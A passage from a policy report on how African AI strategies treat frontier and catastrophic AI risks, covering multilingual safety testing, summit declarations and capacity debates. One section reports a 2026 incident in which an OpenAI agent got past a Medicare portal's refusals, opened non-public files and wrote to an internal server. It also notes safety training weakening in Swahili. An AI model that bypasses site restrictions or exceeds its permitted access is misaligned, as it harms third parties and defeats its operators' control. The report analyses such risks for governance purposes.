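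The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the automated judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. That disagreement matters for a small country because automated marking is the cheapest way to test many models. If it works less well in Swahili than in English, Kenya will need to pay people to read the answers or risk missing dangerous ones.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has since cited the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which discusses how safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with less training data. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The worry is that a model that refuses to help with a pathogen in English might help someone who asks in Swahili or mixes the two languages. The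 joint exercise did not test requests about weapons, so this is an inference from how models handled other harmful requests. The inference is plausible, and it gives Kenya a good reason to ask developers for their Swahili results.

Kenya also took part in a later exercise testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One strand dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another with cybersecurity. Four Kenyans appear to have contributed. As in the earlier exercises, the testers were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models.

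Membership has given Kenya experience and contacts, but the exercises did not give it early warning about new models. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public when the network tested them, so Kenya could not have learned from the multilingual results what an unreleased model would be able to do.

### South Africa's G20 and BRICS year

South Africa chaired the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2025. Its presidency set up three task forces, including one on "Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development". As the title suggests, the presidency approached AI mainly as a development issue.

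South Africa's position on risk is easier to see in the statement on AI governance that it and the other members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, agreed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders wanted to protect against malicious uses of AI and called for systems that help detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation. They also wanted people to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" over AI. The statement covers only non-military uses and does not mention biological weapons.

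The BRICS leaders also asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. But the danger they described was that a few actors would control AGI and make other countries dependent on them. This is a serious concern for South Africa, which has no frontier developer. It differs from the risk of an AI system that nobody controls, and the remedies could conflict. Spreading powerful models widely would reduce dependence but also make the models easier for criminals to obtain.

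### Did the language reach the national documents?

| Document | Frontier-risk texts its government had signed by then | What reached the document |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's policy, April 2023 | None | Nothing could |
| AU strategy, July 2024 | None | One line on existential risk, independent of any signature |
| South Africa's framework, August 2024 | None | Nothing on advanced-AI hazards |
| Kenya's strategy, March 2025 | Bletchley and Seoul | A summary of Bletchley without the hazards it names |
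| Nigeria's strategy, draft August 2024, published September 2025 | Bletchley and Seoul | A reference to Bletchley; no sign of the Seoul language |
| South Africa's withdrawn draft, April 2026 | None | Two sentences on highly capable models |

**Nigeria** had signed the Seoul statement three months before it released its draft and sixteen months before the final text. The ministry that published the strategy must have known about the summits, because Condia reports that its minister, Bosun Tijani, attended Bletchley in person. Yet the draft's references to existential risk and alignment came from the consultancy PwC, not from either declaration, and the ministry has not explained why. Its main workshop took place a month before the Seoul summit, which may help to explain the draft but not the final text, published more than a year later.

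**Kenya** had even more to draw on, because it had taken part in the multilingual test before it launched its strategy. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, also supported the drafting, so the drafters had contacts who could have explained the declaration. No public document explains why the strategy leaves out the hazards. One likely factor is that the ICT ministry wrote the strategy, while a presidential envoy represented Kenya in the network. Another is that the public consultation raised other worries.

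The later Paris statement may also have made the omission easier. Kenya launched its strategy six weeks after the Paris summit, and a drafter who checked the latest declaration would have found nothing on weapons or escape from human control. The same was true for Nigeria's final text, but not for its draft, which appeared when the Seoul statement was the newest one. Kenya could still cover these risks in the national policy it is preparing. Kimaiyo reported that policymakers and researchers met at Daystar University in September 2026 to discuss the findings of the *International AI Safety Report*.

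**Rwanda** approved its policy before any of these texts existed. Its ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, attended the Bletchley Park summit, and its government endorsed the Seoul statement. The dates therefore don't explain why published accounts of the National AI Agency's later mandate mention neither misuse nor control.

**South Africa** signed neither text on frontier risk, but its 2026 draft was the only one of the national documents to propose separate regulatory thresholds for highly capable models. The draft also proposed an AI safety institute. The department did not say where it got the idea for the thresholds. They resemble the plan ministers made in Seoul, but the European Union's AI Act is a more likely source, because it has its own threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models and the department had already drawn on it for the risk tiers.

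The **African Union** had signed none of these texts when it told its Commission to lead on "existential risks" in global debates. The Commission first signed a summit declaration seven months later, in Paris, and that declaration does not mention existential risks.

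## Whether African AI strategies should plan for catastrophic risk

African researchers, ministers and business people disagree about whether governments such as Nigeria's or Rwanda's should spend scarce capacity on catastrophic AI risks. Some want development to come first. Others argue that AI can badly hurt a state that didn't build it, that safety needs an African definition, or that regional bodies should do this work. These views overlap, and some people hold more than one. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, co-wrote five of the works discussed below, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent works would be.

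### Development first

The case for putting development first has four premises:

1. African governments have little money and few specialist staff.
2. Their citizens have urgent needs, such as electricity and clinics, that governments already know how to meet.
3. No African state builds frontier models, so none can make them safer at the source.
4. The worst dangers of AI are uncertain and may be far off.

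If all four hold, officials should spend their time on access to AI and on the harms people already suffer.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and the region's countries average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the World Health Organization's threshold for universal care.

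Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian investor, has said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. Abiy Ahmed, the Ethiopian prime minister who is the AU Assembly's champion for AI, is far keener on AI but also ranks its dangers low, saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Bosun Tijani, a Nigerian minister, said at the Kigali summit in 2025 that African countries need "clarity on what they want to do with AI". Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI* describes a summit full of talk about use cases and solutions.

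A government that accepted Elumelu's argument would have no AI strategy. The four governments rejected it when they decided to promote data centres, language models and start-ups, so they need another reason for leaving catastrophic risks out of their strategies.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, reconstruct the best argument for putting development first, which is that safety is a kind of luxury good that governments buy once they have met basic needs. One of their two replies is that AI's most important risks for Africa have already arrived, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. This doesn't support planning for catastrophe, since people who put development first also want to deal with present harms.

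Their other, better reply is that governments don't simply discover a trade-off between safety and opportunity, because technology companies influence which issues count as priorities. There is some evidence that outside money supports adoption. According to Nanfuka, writing for CIPESA, the Gates Foundation put $17.5 million into Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, and Google funds a South African AI research centre. But the British government and the Canadian funder IDRC supported two of the main African papers on AI safety. The same funders also supported Kenya's strategy, which leaves out most advanced-AI hazards, so a funder's identity is a poor guide to what a document will contain.

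The strongest objection to putting development first is that poor countries have more reason to insure against disaster. Ireri and colleagues calculate that a loss of $200 billion would be about 150% of Kenya's annual output but about 6% of Britain's. Britain could draw on its reserves and borrow the rest, while Kenya, with reserves of about $10 billion, might see its currency collapse and need decades of outside support.

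People who put development first can answer that a chapter on catastrophe protects no one if nobody carries it out, and that writing it takes time from the few officials who understand the subject. Whether this objection holds depends on how well African governments carry out their AI plans.

### Published comparisons of capacity

Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, scored twenty countries on a twelve-point rubric that covers the design and delivery of policy, including institutions, funding, legal and ethical grounding, monitoring and outside engagement. Over half of the countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring framework. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest. Column Content, a private company that Shehu heads, produced the study, according to Tech Labari's news summary of the same title.

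Techeconomy reported that Nigeria scored 18 out of 24, in the second tier, despite having no dedicated budget, enforceable law or monitoring framework. A country can therefore get three-quarters of the marks without the things that make a plan binding. If each of the twelve criteria carries two points, those three gaps would account for all six points Nigeria lost. However, the OECD records a monitoring mechanism in Nigeria's final strategy, so the assessors may have worked from the draft or set a higher standard.

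Iluobe and Selvan compared AI strategies from thirteen countries and the AU with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026, scoring each for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. Every strategy scored "high" on development.

| Government | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
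| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |

These scores measure the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management, a much broader category than the hazards of advanced AI. Nigeria gets the top mark for its formal risk categories, although its ministry proposed no remedy for existential risk or misalignment. Small differences between the scores probably mean little, because they rest on two people's reading and don't always match the accompanying text. For example, the strategy table rates Ethiopia's attention to safety "medium-high", but the text groups it with countries focused mainly on adoption. The broad finding is more reliable. Governments that discussed risk nearly always meant familiar problems such as disinformation, privacy and bias, and paid little attention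 to risks from increasingly capable frontier systems. Morocco stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, so a government with similar constraints can at least acknowledge them in writing.

CIPESA's *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report* covers fourteen countries, none of which had a law specifically on AI. It found that data protection authorities were short of money and staff and often lacked the expertise to audit complex AI systems. In Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya, these authorities hold some of the strongest legal powers over AI. They are the obvious candidates for extra safety duties, but may be unable to perform the duties they already have.

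On this evidence, an expensive commitment such as a national laboratory for testing frontier models would most likely go unfunded, as other projects have. But some preparation costs very little. A government can name the official who receives warnings about dangerous AI, put a safety clause in its contracts with AI companies, or run a one-day exercise with the central bank. None of these would noticeably slow the building of clinics, so the argument for putting development first is a weak objection to them, though a strong one to the laboratory.

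### States that only use AI

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, asked whether countries of the Global South could influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risk. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, gave reasons why these countries should want that influence.

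One argument for planning for catastrophic risk has three premises. The first is that technology spreads fast. In Myanmar, under 1% of people had internet access in 2011 and about 44% had it by 2020, and the platforms that came with it, none of them built in Myanmar, helped to spread hate speech and ethnic violence. The second is that AI will give attackers abilities they now lack, such as finding software flaws automatically, running many cyberattacks at once, or following step-by-step instructions for a biological weapon. The third is that weak institutions and recurring wars make the same attack more damaging. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017.

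Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers. Two of them, deadlier armed conflict and AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, could clearly cause a catastrophe. Lasting dictatorship and mass manipulation might too, if they became severe enough. The economic and cultural dangers are serious but are not among the hazards this report examines.

Sceptics say that armed groups in poor countries lack the expertise and computing power to use the most advanced systems. Abungu and colleagues answer that outsiders already supply such groups, and cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates armed factions in Sudan. Civilian products can also become weapons, and prices fall over time. This reply works well for drones but is weaker for biological weapons, because a chatbot's instructions don't provide a laboratory or practical skill, and Abungu and colleagues rely on forecasts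 rather than cases for that threat. A pathogen released elsewhere would still cross borders, though, so an African state could suffer from such a weapon even if nobody in Africa could make one.

A national strategy can help limit the damage from an AI disaster, even though officials in Nairobi can't make an American model safer. Backup payment systems, disease surveillance and hospital generators are useful whether an AI agent, an ordinary criminal or a flood causes the disaster. That makes preparation easier to justify to a finance ministry, but it also suggests that much of it belongs in disaster and health plans, which the AI strategy can refer to.

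### The Australian health portal

An incident in June 2026 offers a partial test. OpenAI researchers had asked an AI agent to study public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation of its capabilities. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around restrictions on a site run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance scheme, after the site refused some of its requests. The agent reached the systems behind a portal for Medicare statistics, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data. Three other government bodies may also have been affected.

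| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the activity while reviewing its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at a public address for reporting software flaws |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and said an investigation would look at why government systems failed to detect it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

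The incident may not have been a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the site had directed visitors to an address that supplied data without a login, so the agent may have just followed the site's directions. That would not obviously explain the files it allegedly wrote, but by 25 September neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

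The incident supports the main premise of the exposure argument. Australia had not built or asked for the agent, and its membership of the international network of AI safety institutes gave it no early warning. The government found out only because the developer chose to tell it, 84 days later.

The Australian case is much weaker evidence about the effect of weaker defences, because Australia is rich and has a capable cybersecurity agency, yet it noticed nothing. If the cause was a badly configured website, any state could make the same mistake. A poorer state would probably have more such sites and fewer people checking them, but this is an inference, since nobody has published a comparable African case.

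The harm was also small. The agent acted against its operators' intentions, which is one part of loss of control, but there is no sign that OpenAI tried to stop it and failed. The case did not involve biological weapons. It does show how a more dangerous incident could begin, with an agent crossing a boundary while nobody in the affected country knows. Nigeria's rule that organisations must report cyber incidents within 72 hours would be little use in such a case, because a victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Requiring the developer to notify the affected state would help, and African governments could write that requirement into their agreements with AI companies.

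### A definition of safety from African conditions

At the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety would spread with the technology once countries agreed on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026) objected in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, so Kenyan interviewees who wanted to define safety for the Global South now have an advocate among the drafters.

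The argument is roughly that countries that build AI decide what safety currently means and set most of the tests for it. Those tests miss failures that occur under African conditions, and the harms that most affect Africans are rarely treated as safety problems. On this view, African states should therefore redefine safety based on their own conditions.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to set out an AI safety agenda for Africa. It describes AI safety as a "socio-technical discourse" about significant threats to the security of humanity and the environment. The risks it lists include election deepfakes, online abuse of women, lost call-centre jobs, pressure on fresh water, and electronic waste. It cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41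 African countries. Only Kenya had evidence from all three of government policy, government action and groups outside government. The index stopped collecting data in November 2023, before any of the five documents except Rwanda's policy was published, so it shows where the countries started.

They propose five measures:

- **Rights-based policy**, with legal safeguards for the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms.
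- **An African AI Safety Institute** to test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- **Public education about AI**, from school lessons to media campaigns.
- **An early warning system** for deepfakes and mass manipulation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
- **An annual AU forum on AI safety and security**, with a mandate of at least ten years, a yearly report on incidents and joint negotiations with technology companies.

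Only the institute and the forum could do much about advanced-AI hazards. The early warning system would detect false content, but not an AI agent probing a power company. "Loss of control" appears in one of the paper's headings, but the passage under it is about military drones, mercenaries and armed groups that use AI for propaganda. These are real problems in the Sahel, but none involves an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

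One objection to a wide definition is that it lets people overlook the rarest dangers. Segun has a reasonable answer. In a discussion at the University of Cape Town, recorded in the university's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), he warned against copying the European AI Act without adapting it, because laws that nobody enforces give an illusion of protection. A rule against a hazard that no local official can recognise would give the same illusion.

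Ireri and colleagues propose a better approach, which keeps the usual idea of a severe risk but changes its scale and the ways it could arise. OpenAI's safety framework counts economic damage as severe only when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, a loss most African economies could not survive. Ireri and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of a country's annual output, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. By that measure, a loss of about $40 million would be severe in São Tomé and Príncipe. A single ransomware attack could cost that much, so ordinary crime may still qualify as a severe risk in the smallest states.

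The definition also requires that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. The second condition keeps the category narrow but will be hard to apply. If a clinic's AI adviser gives bad advice during a power cut, with one nurse on duty for eighty patients, investigators may never settle whether patients would have been harmed without the AI.

Ireri and colleagues draw their evidence that foreign tests work poorly in Africa mostly from infrastructure and health. Only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and African countries supply about 1% of the world's health data. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to spend $50 million on AI tools for 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues compare this to the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The campaign used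 much the same method everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but it failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed. The parasite itself was the same danger in Africa as elsewhere, and a general-purpose model would be too.

They conclude that AI systems that pursue the wrong goals are more likely to reveal failures common to all such systems in Africa than to fail in uniquely African ways, because conditions there differ from those in training. This counts against a fully separate African definition. Loss of control means the same thing in Kigali as in San Francisco, and African researchers can add tests under conditions that developers haven't tried.

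### Regional testing and national response

Testing a frontier model takes computing power, skilled staff and the developer's cooperation. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, according to Segun and colleagues, who name this as a main obstacle to evaluating models on the continent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, claims that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That is too low, since *Toward an African Agenda* alone has 25 authors, though not all of them are based in Africa. The post adds that most people doing this work also have other jobs. If no single country has enough people or computers, running a separate small programme in each of the African Union's 55 member states would waste both.

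Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, by Joanna Wiaterek, Abungu and Chinasa Okolo, proposes using the Africa AI Council to build up a pool of researchers, set up testing platforms and gather evidence of local effects. On this view, a national strategy is the wrong place to deal with catastrophic risk. A regional body could also bargain with developers more effectively than Rwanda or Kenya could alone. The African institute that Segun and colleagues want would be well suited to do the testing, although it would start with local models, which are far less dangerous than the foreign models that most need testing.

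The record of continental bodies is the main reason for doubt. In April 2026, the AU's Peace and Security Council was still asking for a study it had requested 22 months earlier. South Africa's proposed safety institute might have offered a quicker start by also serving neighbouring countries, but it was dropped along with the draft policy. *Priorities for Africa*, a brief by Tombe and Kilungu for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that global governance isn't enough and that states need their own oversight bodies. It also calls for national AI strategies to include cooperation between countries of the Global South, which would make the strategies a way to share work rather than an alternative to sharing it.

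Pooling also can't replace a government during an emergency. A regional laboratory could warn Kenya that a new model is good at breaking into payment systems, but only Kenyan authorities could order a mobile-money operator to install a fix, or take over communications if payments stopped. Someone in Nairobi also has to receive the warning and know what to do with it.

A national strategy should name the office that receives warnings from developers and foreign institutes, the authority that leads the response, and the laws under which it can act. This costs little, and no regional body can do it. The strategy can leave model testing to a shared institute and commit the government to contributing staff. The Australian case shows why even naming an office to receive warnings matters. OpenAI's message went to a public inbox and took five days to reach the agency that handles cyberattacks. Information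 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported emails and text messages showing further delays in Canberra.
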